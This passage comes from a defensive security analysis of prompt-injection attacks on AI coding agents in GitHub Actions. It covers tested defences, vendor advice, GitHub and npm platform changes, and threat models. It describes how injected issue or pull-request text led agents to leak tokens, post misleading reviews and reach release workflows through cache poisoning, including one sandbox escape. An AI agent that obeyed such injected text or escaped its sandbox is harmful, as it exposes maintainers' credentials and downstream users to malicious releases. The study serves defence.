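| Low-cost combination: no stored token, fewer tools, no Markdown files | 2 | 4 |
| Low-cost combination plus the filter on authors | 0 | 3 |

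GitHub's standard action for fetching source code normally leaves a copy of the repository's token on the runner, where an agent may find it. A one-line setting prevents this. It stopped three attacks without making any tasks fail, so Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every project that uses the action, with or without an agent. Of the five published example workflows they tested on GitHub, only Google's already had the setting. The setting does not protect other credentials, such as the key for the model.

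Removing the agent's access to shell commands stopped the credential thefts but also prevented the agent from completing one task that needed those commands. Removing access had no effect on the four attacks that manipulated the agent's review, because the agent could overlook a flaw without running a command.

Removing Markdown files stops the agent from reading an attacker's CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, but also hides legitimate documentation changes from it. This protection may not last, because Gemini CLI already loads custom commands from another type of file. The low-cost combination of defences did not stop one attack that manipulated the review through the pull request's text and another that increased the owner's bill.

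Letting only trusted authors start the agent stopped all nine attacks, but this partly reflects the choice of attacks. Each came in a pull request from someone outside the trusted list, so the agent never ran. A stolen trusted account or a configuration file that a maintainer had already merged would get past the check. The check can also be faulty, as Anthropic's was when it accepted any GitHub App.

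The filter alone did as well as the filter with the low-cost combination, and it kept one more task working. The other measures would still matter for attacks that get past the filter, but the tests included none. Five tasks are also too few to show how much useful work the filter blocks. A project that gets most of its pull requests from newcomers would lose most of its automatic reviews.

Isbarov and colleagues left human approval of each run out of their scoring because it changes the service. If a maintainer has to look at the contribution first, the agent becomes a tool for that maintainer, and the protection depends on what the maintainer notices.

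The agent that could advise but not merge scored worst. The score counts leaked credentials and misleading reviews, which this restriction doesn't prevent. But the restriction does stop the agent from merging malicious code by itself, so it may do more to prevent a malicious release than the score suggests, as long as the person who merges doesn't simply trust the review.

The tests left out GitInject's two attacks through issues because all seven set-ups protect only the pull request route, so they don't show how well these measures would protect an agent that sorts issues, like the ones at Cline and google/draco. For issues, the researchers suggest letting only a project's members or owners start the agent, which is a poor fit for an agent meant to answer strangers.

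### Vendors' advice and GitHub's design for agents

Microsoft recommends a "Rule of Two" for workflows with an agent. No workflow should combine all three: input from strangers, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. This is stricter than Willison's trifecta, which covers sending data out but not changing things. But it can also miss an attack path through the build cache if the maintainer doesn't count the cache as a sensitive system.

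Microsoft also advises maintainers to state in the agent's standing instructions that issues, comments and files are untrusted data, and that the agent must refuse anything outside its one task. Microsoft presents this as an extra layer that blocks simple attacks. These instructions shouldn't be the main defence, because the model may not follow them.

The companies that make the agents put more emphasis on who can start them, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not always followed their own advice. Anthropic's issue-sorting example, which Isbarov and colleagues tested, also put no limit on the agent's tools. Maintainers who copy an example are likely to get its settings without the warning.

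Microsoft points to GitHub Agentic Workflows as a more complete design. By default, these workflows don't give the agent write access, and separate jobs carry out the writes it requests. Those jobs can't guarantee that the agent's requests are sensible, so one of them could still post a misleading review.

According to InfoQ, Agentic Workflows also has budget controls, which should limit the attack that runs up the owner's bill. In GitInject's tests, only the filter on authors stopped that attack. Nobody has yet tested Agentic Workflows with GitInject, so the case for its design rests only on the argument, a good one, that an agent can't leak a powerful token it never holds.

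### What GitHub and npm changed

In December 2025, GitHub made `pull_request_target` always use the workflow file from the default branch. According to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), this prevents attackers from using outdated, vulnerable workflows that remain on other branches. GitHub made larger changes in 2026. It summarised those made up to July in a single post and has made several more since.

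| Date in 2026 | Change | Does it apply automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| May | npm can hold each upload until a maintainer approves it | No |
| 18 June | The standard checkout action refuses common ways of fetching a stranger's code into a privileged job | Yes from 16 July, for workflows that follow a major version tag |
| 18 June | Administrators can limit who starts workflows, and through which events (preview) | No |
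| 26 June | Runs that outsiders can start get read-only access to the default branch's cache | Yes |
| By July | npm makes high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after certain account changes | Yes |
| By July | npm 12 disables most install scripts, and dependencies from outside the registry | Yes, for people who use npm 12 |
| 28 July | GitHub holds runs it considers suspicious until a collaborator approves them | Yes, in public repositories |
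| September | Maintainers can set each workflow's access to the cache | No |
| October | Lockfiles fix the exact version of every action in a workflow | No |
| October | A package firewall checks downloads by runners and agents (preview) | No, and only for enterprise customers |
| 2 December (planned) | GitHub blocks `pull_request_target` in public repositories | Yes, unless the project has its own rule |

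According to GitHub, workflows that pin the action by cryptographic hash or minor version don't get the safer checkout until somebody updates them. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) is too broad in reporting that the change covers workflows that had pinned an earlier release. The usual advice to pin actions by hash therefore delays security improvements as well as protecting a project from malicious changes.

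The new rules on who can start workflows are broader. By default, everyone with write access can start one. The rules can cover many repositories at once and take effect before a run begins, so one badly written workflow file can't override them (GitHub, 2026). An administrator could use them to ban `pull_request_target` or to keep low-trust accounts from starting any workflow.

GitHub planned to start blocking `pull_request_target` by default on 2 November, then postponed the change by a month. It scheduled two trial periods of two hours each in November, during which affected workflows would fail, so that maintainers could find the ones they needed to fix.

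npm 12 would have blocked the installation script in Khan's test on the copy of Cline's repository. But that agent could run any command, so an attacker could have tried to get the code running in another way. Restricting the agent's commands is therefore the stronger defence.

None of the automatic changes reliably keeps a stranger's issue from reaching an agent. For agents that sort issues, the most useful change is the new cache default, which takes effect after the agent has failed to resist an injection.

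### Limiting what a compromised runner can reach

A release workflow that restores nothing from a shared cache can't pick up poisoned files, no matter how the attacker got into the other workflow. Cline made this change on the day of Khan's post. GitHub's new default is weaker because it restricts only runs that outsiders can start. Workflows that start on a push, on a schedule or by hand can still write to the default branch's cache, so an attacker who gets into one of them could poison it.

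GitHub's `cache-mode` setting, added in September, can narrow access further by giving each workflow only the cache access it needs (Gooding, 2026, *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk*). It can also restore write access to a `pull_request_target` workflow, and GitHub warns that this brings back the risk of cache poisoning.

Read-only access doesn't protect secrets that a project has cached by mistake. *What a GitHub Actions Cache Can Expose to Anyone* (Sultan, 2026) warns that attackers can obtain these secrets through pull requests from forks. Maintainers therefore need to check what they save in the cache as well as who can write to it.

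Limits on outgoing connections can stop an attacker from sending stolen data to a server, as they did in GitInject's live runs. GitHub is also testing a network firewall for runners. InfoQ describes it as logging traffic so that teams can spot unusual destinations, which helps them investigate a theft but doesn't stop it.

Even a strict firewall would not have stopped the "Comment and Control" attacks, because the credentials left through GitHub, which an agent that comments on issues has to be able to reach. Cache poisoning also uses GitHub's service, so blocking other destinations doesn't prevent it.

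### Protecting the authority to publish

Khan's recommendation to publish nightly builds under a separate identity follows from how the registries grant access, though nobody has tested it experimentally. A separate identity also makes human approval more practical, because a maintainer can approve each production release while nightly builds go out at 2 AM without approval.

Real attacks give mixed evidence on short-lived credentials. A credential that lasted minutes would have been useless by the time somebody published Cline 2.3.0, but the TanStack attackers used theirs before it expired. Short lifetimes protect well against someone who steals a credential to use later, but much less against an attacker who is inside the release workflow while it runs.

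All stored credentials need to be revoked after an attack, which both Cline and Aqua failed to do. The safest approach is to revoke them all at once and then check that they no longer work. GitHub now offers tools that let users revoke their own credentials.

Revoking a token quickly can cause further damage. daily.dev's *GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning is eating open source*, a summary of a developer's blog post, describes a trap in the TanStack malware that deletes the user's personal files when the owner revokes a token. If that is right, a victim may need to disconnect and clean the infected machine before revoking the token, which gives the attacker more time to use it.

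Requiring a human to approve publication is the defence most likely to stop an attacker who controls the genuine release workflow. With npm's staged publishing, the attacker also has to pass a maintainer's second authentication factor. One developer quoted by InfoQ points out that the workflow then "never sees any keys that can publish independently". In an attack like the one on TanStack, this should keep the malicious versions off npm until a maintainer responds.

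The approval helps more when the maintainer has a reason to be suspicious. A request to approve 84 unplanned versions would be a clear warning, but a planned release altered by a poisoned cache would look normal. At Tiledesk, a maintainer published seven altered versions without noticing.

Some developers would prefer authors to sign their own packages, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. According to a commenter quoted by InfoQ, npm has rejected proposals for this for a decade. Another commenter replied that a compromised build system would sign the malicious package too. That is true if the build system has the key. If only a maintainer has it, signing would work more like staged publishing, because the attacker would need to get the maintainer to sign.

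### Slowing down distribution

Waiting before updating a package gives other people time to find malicious code. A project whose update tool waited three days would not have received Cline's unauthorised version. The delay can work even if no other user is harmed first, because security companies monitor new releases. But delaying updates doesn't protect people who install a package for the first time while a malicious version is current, and it postpones ordinary bug fixes.

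GitHub's package firewall (GitHub, 2026) can enforce a waiting period for a whole company. It can also check for known malware and for new versions that lack the provenance attestation earlier versions had. The attestation check suits attacks like the one on Axios but not the one on TanStack.

Lockfiles protect projects from altered actions in a similar way, and the tj-actions and Trivy attacks are good evidence for pinning exact versions. GitHub (2026) warns that locking doesn't show whether the chosen version is safe, so someone still has to review it first.

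### Who bears the costs

Builds are slower without the cache because the runner has to download or rebuild files it could have reused. The slowdown probably matters little for release workflows, since most projects publish far less often than they run tests. GitHub says its read-only default affects a small set of workflows. Their jobs still run but don't save to the cache, and a maintainer who wants the speed back has to add a separate workflow that fills the cache after a trusted event.

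Filtering by author puts newcomers at a disadvantage. The agent reviews established contributors' work immediately, while newcomers, who probably need the help most, wait for a person. A volunteer project that relies on the agent to save time must then review newcomers' contributions itself, which is work it had hoped to avoid.

Approval requirements also add to maintainers' work. When GitHub holds a suspicious run, someone with write access has to decide whether to release it. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) notes that GitHub hasn't disclosed how it detects such runs or how many false alarms it expects. The article advises maintainers not to approve unclear cases just to clear the queue, but tired volunteers may do so if false alarms are common.

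Critics quoted by InfoQ say npm's 72-hour account restriction is too short because maintainers travel and take leave. One reports buying the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars. Owning the domain could have let the buyer reset the author's password and gain access to software that about 70,000 companies used. An author who no longer controls the email address might not notice the reset within three days, or at all.

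Some useful measures need little ongoing work. A maintainer can stop storing the token in the checkout, remove the cache from the release workflow, and set up trusted publishing with ordinary tokens disabled, none of which requires a decision at every release. Staged publishing takes more work because someone has to be available for each release.

LeMagIT's *CI/CD : GitHub décline son arsenal pour limiter les attaques* (2026) argues that GitHub's strategy will work only if the whole ecosystem agrees to use the tools. InfoQ notes that only the moderate changes arrive automatically, while trusted and staged publishing remain optional and adoption is uneven. A project that has done nothing since June is therefore better protected against a poisoned cache than Cline was, but a publishing token it stored years ago may still be enough for an attacker to release a new version.

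## Do threat models of the agent alone underestimate the risk?

A list of what an issue-sorting agent may do will not include a publication token that the project stored years ago. Someone who judges the agent's risk by that list will miss the token, even if an attacker could reach it through the agent. This was an easy mistake to make with Cline's triage workflow. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) notes that the workflow had no access to the secrets for publishing releases but shared a build cache with the nightly release.

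In the public cases that involve an agent, a threat model of the agent alone would usually have identified a real weakness but underestimated the harm it could cause. Threat models of the build automation do much better, because good ones already cover most of what happens after an attacker gets code running.

### What each threat model counts

Suppose a project has one workflow in which an agent labels issues and a separate nightly workflow that publishes a package. An agent-only threat model includes wrong labels, misleading comments and the theft of any key the agent can read. A pipeline-only threat model analyzes the risks of the build automation and treats the agent as an ordinary step. It includes the cache that the two workflows share and the token in the nightly workflow, but it may omit the risk that the wording of an issue can cause commands to run. A whole-path threat model starts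 with the issue and covers both the agent and the pipeline.

Published frameworks don't fit these types exactly. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks, released a list for AI agents in December 2025. OWASP says it covers agents that act "across complex workflows", so it isn't limited to the language model. The ten entries include hijacked goals, misused tools, unexpected code execution, and abuse of identity and privileges. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains the last of these as agents reusing, escalating or leaking access they have inherited.

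A team that applied this list to Cline would have had good reason to worry about the triage agent. But none of the ten headings mentions a build cache or the authority to publish. The supply chain entry covers compromised tools and prompts that reach an agent, whereas at Cline the attacker probably used the agent to get into a supply chain.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) also classifies incidents by what happens at the agent. It gives the Amazon Q incident as an example of tool misuse because the planted prompt told the agent to delete files. An analyst of the build automation would probably start with the GitHub token whose excessive permissions let somebody plant the prompt.

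OWASP's older list for CI/CD covers risks in the build pipeline, including poorly managed credentials and "poisoned pipeline execution", in which an outsider gets commands into a build without access to the build system. The SLSA threat model covers threats to a package from its source through the build to the user, including a poisoned build cache. A team can use either framework without knowing how hostile code first reached a runner, so both apply widely, but they give little help in deciding whether an agent that reads issues is a likely entry point for an attacker.

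*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a threat model of the whole path. A kill chain divides an attack into stages so that defenders can look for ways to stop each one. The paper's seven stages are injection, jailbreaking (getting a language model to do what it was trained or told to refuse), reconnaissance, persistence, remote control, lateral movement and the final harmful action. It criticises earlier research for concentrating on the first two.

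Lateral movement in this framework mostly means spreading through AI applications, for example from one agent to another or from one user's email assistant to another's. The paper's 36 cases do include a software supply chain attack. The security company Trail of Bits showed that text in a GitHub issue could lead GitHub's Copilot to insert a backdoor that would pass human review.

The framework is less suited to an attack that moves beyond the AI application. Brodt and colleagues place code execution in their last stage, but at Cline it came early. They write that the severity of the outcome "is bounded by the capabilities of the compromised application", which was not true of Cline's triage workflow because of the shared cache. They partly allow for this by noting that code execution "may start a new kill chain unrelated to promptware's kill chain". A risk analysis for a build system has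 to include that second chain.

### Four cases compared

The table applies the three kinds of threat model to the main cases. These are judgements in hindsight, and a shared cache is much easier to recognise as dangerous once someone has described an attack through it.

| Case | Agent-only | Pipeline-only | Whole-path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | Finds that a stranger's issue can run commands and expose a model key. Misses the cache and the publication tokens. | Finds the shared cache, and nightly tokens that can publish production versions. May miss the issue as a way in. | Finds the route from the issue to the tokens. Misses the failed token revocation unless it covers recovery. |
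| Claude Code action | Finds that the agent can leak credentials. Misses the write access those credentials can obtain. | Finds that a workflow's identity can be exchanged for write access. May miss the issue as a way in. | Finds the route to the action's code. May miss the faulty check on who can start the agent. |
| Codex | Finds wrong labels and a stolen model key. Misses the tokens in the runner's memory and the route to the release. | Finds the cache link to a more privileged build, where one exists. May miss the issue as a way in. | Finds a possible route to the npm package. Can't establish without tests whether each step works. |
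| Trivy, February 2026 | Finds nothing, because the workflow had no agent. | Finds a stranger's code running with access to a powerful token. | Finds the same as pipeline-only. |

The agent-only threat model misses the route to a release in all four cases. Testing the agent more thoroughly might not help, because simulators that left out most of the runner also missed most of the attacks that worked on GitHub.

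How much the pipeline-only threat model misses depends on its assumptions. An analyst who assumes that any workflow a stranger can start might run hostile code would find the dangerous part of every path in the table. An analyst who looks only for places where a workflow runs a stranger's code or pastes a stranger's text into a command could conclude that the workflows at Cline and Codex were safe. Ordinary scanners have the same limitation. Wang and colleagues had to specify which inputs were instructions to an agent before two of these scanners could detect the risk.

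The faulty check in the Claude Code action shows a limit of all three approaches. An analyst who believed Anthropic's documentation would have assumed the check blocked strangers' issues, and so would not have traced a path from one. A whole-path threat model shows how much depends on such a check, but somebody still has to test whether the check works.

A threat model also has to cover later attacks that the first theft makes possible. Aqua restored Trivy's repository after the February attack, but a more harmful attack followed in March, and according to Snyk, it relied on credentials from the first.

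### Two analyses of the Codex labelling workflow

Two groups published analyses of OpenAI's labelling workflow for Codex about six months apart. Wang and colleagues used a simplified version of the workflow as their main example in May 2026. Worty and Madder published their path from the workflow to the Codex package on 11 November.

The two accounts very likely describe the same workflow, though perhaps not identical versions. Both describe the same trigger and the same copying of the issue into the agent's instructions. But the paper's example uses version 1 of OpenAI's action, while the old workflow file described earlier fetched the action from its main branch. The researchers may have simplified this detail, or OpenAI may have changed the file.

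Wang and colleagues treated the agent's sandbox as a fixed boundary. They excluded sandbox escapes, attacks that require control of the runner, and conventional flaws "without an LLM agent", such as cache poisoning.

It is debatable whether that phrase excludes cache poisoning that begins with an agent. Either way, the paper's tool would probably not have detected it. The tool follows a stranger's text through variables, files, outputs and calls to reusable workflows, but the paper does not list the build cache among these channels.

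Worty and Madder's path depended on both a sandbox escape and cache poisoning. According to Antipov, the escape supplied the tokens for the cache poisoning. Without the escape, the attacker would have stayed within the boundary that Wang and colleagues drew, and the harm would probably have been close to what they described.

The narrow scope made sense for their study. A tool that reads workflow files can't tell whether a sandbox will hold, and researchers who want to count a new kind of flaw need to separate it from older ones. They also knew attackers could combine new and old flaws, because their introduction describes how the attack on Cline used cache poisoning. The scope becomes a problem only if a maintainer takes the result as an estimate of the worst case. A Codex maintainer who did this would have planned for wrong labels and misuse of the agent's own tools, but not for a malicious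 release.

Wang and colleagues also found the entry point first, by analysing the agent. They list OpenAI as having acknowledged their report, so OpenAI knew months before Depi's publication that strangers could influence the labelling agent. Replacing the agent then would have stopped the later attack path at its first step, even if nobody had known about the remaining steps.

This comparison would be stronger evidence against threat models of the agent alone if Depi had shown that the whole attack path worked under OpenAI's real settings. If the sandbox would have contained the attack under those settings, Wang and colleagues described the practical danger correctly.

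The same scope would have hidden the flaw in the Claude Code action. Wang and colleagues exclude weaknesses in an action's own code, and their tool treats the action's restriction on users as an effective guard. Before Anthropic fixed that restriction in January 2026, a project with the default setting could have passed their analysis despite the flaw.

### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how leaving out the later steps can distort a risk estimate.

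Suppose a stranger's injection succeeds 10% of the time and each success causes the project 1 unit of loss, perhaps from cleaning up comments and replacing a model key. A threat model of the agent alone includes only this loss, so the expected loss is 10% of 1 unit, or 0.1 units.

Now suppose an attacker who controls the agent has a 30% chance of reaching the release job, and from there a 50% chance of publishing an altered package. The chance of completing all three steps is 10% × 30% × 50%, or 1.5%. If a malicious release causes a loss of 1,000 units, this risk adds 15 units to the expected loss. The total is then 15.1 units, or 151 times the agent-only estimate.

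| Change to the example | Expected loss, agent only | Expected loss, whole path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 15.1 |
| The injection succeeds 1% of the time instead of 10% | 0.01 | 1.51 |
| The move to the release job succeeds 3% of the time instead of 30% | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| The move to the release job is impossible | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Making the injection ten times less likely reduces the total by about as much as making the move to the release job ten times less likely. But a project may be able to remove the link between the two jobs completely, for example by no longer using the shared cache in the release workflow if that is the only connection, while no available language model reduces the chance of a successful injection to zero. Removing the link also protects against attackers who get in another way. If an ordinary workflow flaw gave strangers a separate 2% chance of reaching the same runner,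 it would add 3 units to the expected loss, and even a perfect defence against injection would not reduce those 3 units.

The factor of 151 doesn't depend on how often the injection succeeds. Let *p* be the chance of a successful injection, *c* its direct cost, *m* the chance of then reaching the release job, *q* the chance of publishing from there, and *L* the cost of a malicious release. The agent-only estimate is *p* × *c*, and the whole-path estimate is *p* × (*c* + *m* × *q* × *L*). Dividing the second by the first cancels *p* and leaves 1 + *m* × *q* × *L* / *c*. The size of the underestimate therefore depends on the surrounding automation and on how much worse a malicious release is than a hijacked agent. For a project that publishes nothing and has no other valuable systems within reach, the two estimates may be almost equal.

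Repeated attempts make the expected loss harder to estimate. If a stranger can make ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 65%. If the attacker stops after the first success and then tries the later steps once, the expected loss is about 98 units. This is less than ten times 15.1 because the attacker uses only one successful injection. But the attempts may not be independent. In the GitInject experiments, each attack worked with a given language model in all five runs or in none. If the 10% means that a particular wording works on one project in ten, repeating it on the same project achieves nothing and the expected loss stays at 15.1 units.

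The later steps may also depend on the earlier ones. Suppose the attack never succeeds against half of all projects because they are careful. In the careless half, the injection succeeds 20% of the time, the move succeeds 60% of the time and publication always succeeds. The averages across all projects are still 10%, 30% and 50%, but all three steps succeed in 12% of attempts on careless projects, or 6% of attempts overall. The average expected loss is 60.1, about four times the result from multiplying the averages. A similar problem arises if only skilled attackers can manipulate the agent, because they are probably better at the later steps too. The percentages in such a calculation should therefore describe how often each step succeeds after the earlier steps have succeeded in the same project.

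### Pipeline threat models already covered most of this

People who work on build security could reply, largely correctly, that these attacks can be explained without any reference to language models. The weak workflow in Khan's disclosure about Angular contained no agent and used no secrets. It was dangerous because of cache poisoning, a technique Khan had described almost two years earlier.

*We Hacked the npm Supply Chain of 36 Million Weekly Installs* (2025) describes two more attack paths that don't involve an agent. It shows how an outsider could exploit unsafe handling of pull requests, combined with cache poisoning, to take control of the npm packages cross-fetch and graphql-js. Lupin & Holmes, the company that makes the Depi platform, published it about a year before Depi's work on Codex.

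Judging a workflow only by its own permissions is a mistake whether an agent or a shell script does the work, and maintainers made it before AI agents existed. A project that already assumes hostile code will run in every workflow strangers can start does not need a new threat model for agents.

GitHub's read-only cache default follows this principle. The rule covers an agent that any stranger can start by opening an issue, even though it does not mention agents.

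The objection is weaker for projects that expect hostile code only where a workflow visibly runs it. Khan argues that agents with broad tool access create a "low-friction entry point" to automation that outsiders could previously reach only through code contributions, a compromised maintainer or an ordinary workflow flaw. Snyk likewise considers the Cline attack new because of how it combined well-understood weaknesses. Adding an agent to such a project can let strangers reach a shared cache that only trusted workflows used before.

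### Better language models reduce the risk but not the relative error

Newer language models are harder to manipulate, which lowers the risk of every path that begins with an injection. In the invented example, this lowers both estimates by the same proportion, so the agent-only estimate is still 151 times too small. If nothing else changed, the success rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.07%, or one attempt in 1,500, to bring the whole-path loss down to 0.1.

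Claude Fable 5.1 already did that well in one benchmark's coding scenarios, though not when an automated attacker trained on particular scenarios and an older model sometimes answered in Fable's place.

The objection is therefore reasonable for a project that uses a resistant model and faces attackers who copy known attacks. It is less reassuring for a project that many people would want to compromise, or one whose maintainers can't be sure which model will respond. Better models also don't prevent attacks like the one on Trivy or fix flaws in the software around the agent.

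### Few known attacks, and a biased sample

Cline is the only known case in which a prompt injection probably led to an unauthorised release, and the known harm was small. This is a good reason not to assume that such attacks are common or that the typical loss is as large as the 1,000 units in the example. Ordinary workflow flaws and stolen credentials did far more known damage in 2026. A maintainer with little time should probably start with unsafe pull request workflows and any credentials or caches that several kinds of attack could exploit.

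The small number of cases matters less for judging how severe an attack could be. The conventional attacks show what attackers can do once they control a runner, and they would have the same options if they gained control through an agent. But these attacks don't show how often a prompt injection would give an attacker that control.

Published attack paths are also a biased sample, since researchers rarely write about an agent that refused or a cache that gave the attacker no further access. Brodt and colleagues chose 36 prominent studies and incidents, most of them demonstrations by researchers. Attacks with four or more stages made up none of the three from 2023, seven of the 12 from 2024, and 15 of the 21 from January 2025 through January 2026. Attacks may have become more complex, but researchers may also have started looking for longer paths, which are more likely to attract attention.

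The paper's abstract gives at least 21 attacks with four or more stages, while its breakdown by period adds up to 22. The difference is too small to affect the argument that such attacks are possible. It matters more that neither number measures the share of successful injections that lead to anything further.

This objection is the hardest to answer, because nobody has measured the equivalent of the 30% and 50% in the example. Wang and colleagues' large scan avoids part of the selection problem, but it doesn't extend as far as a release. The evidence can therefore support the claim that agent-only estimates leave out serious outcomes in some projects, but not a general factor by which those estimates are too low.

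A whole-path threat model can also overestimate the risk. An analyst can nearly always imagine one more step, and the added detail may make the attack seem more convincing even though each uncertain step makes it less likely. Five independent steps that each have an even chance of working will all succeed only about 3% of the time. The analysis is more reliable if it records which steps somebody has tested under the project's real settings.
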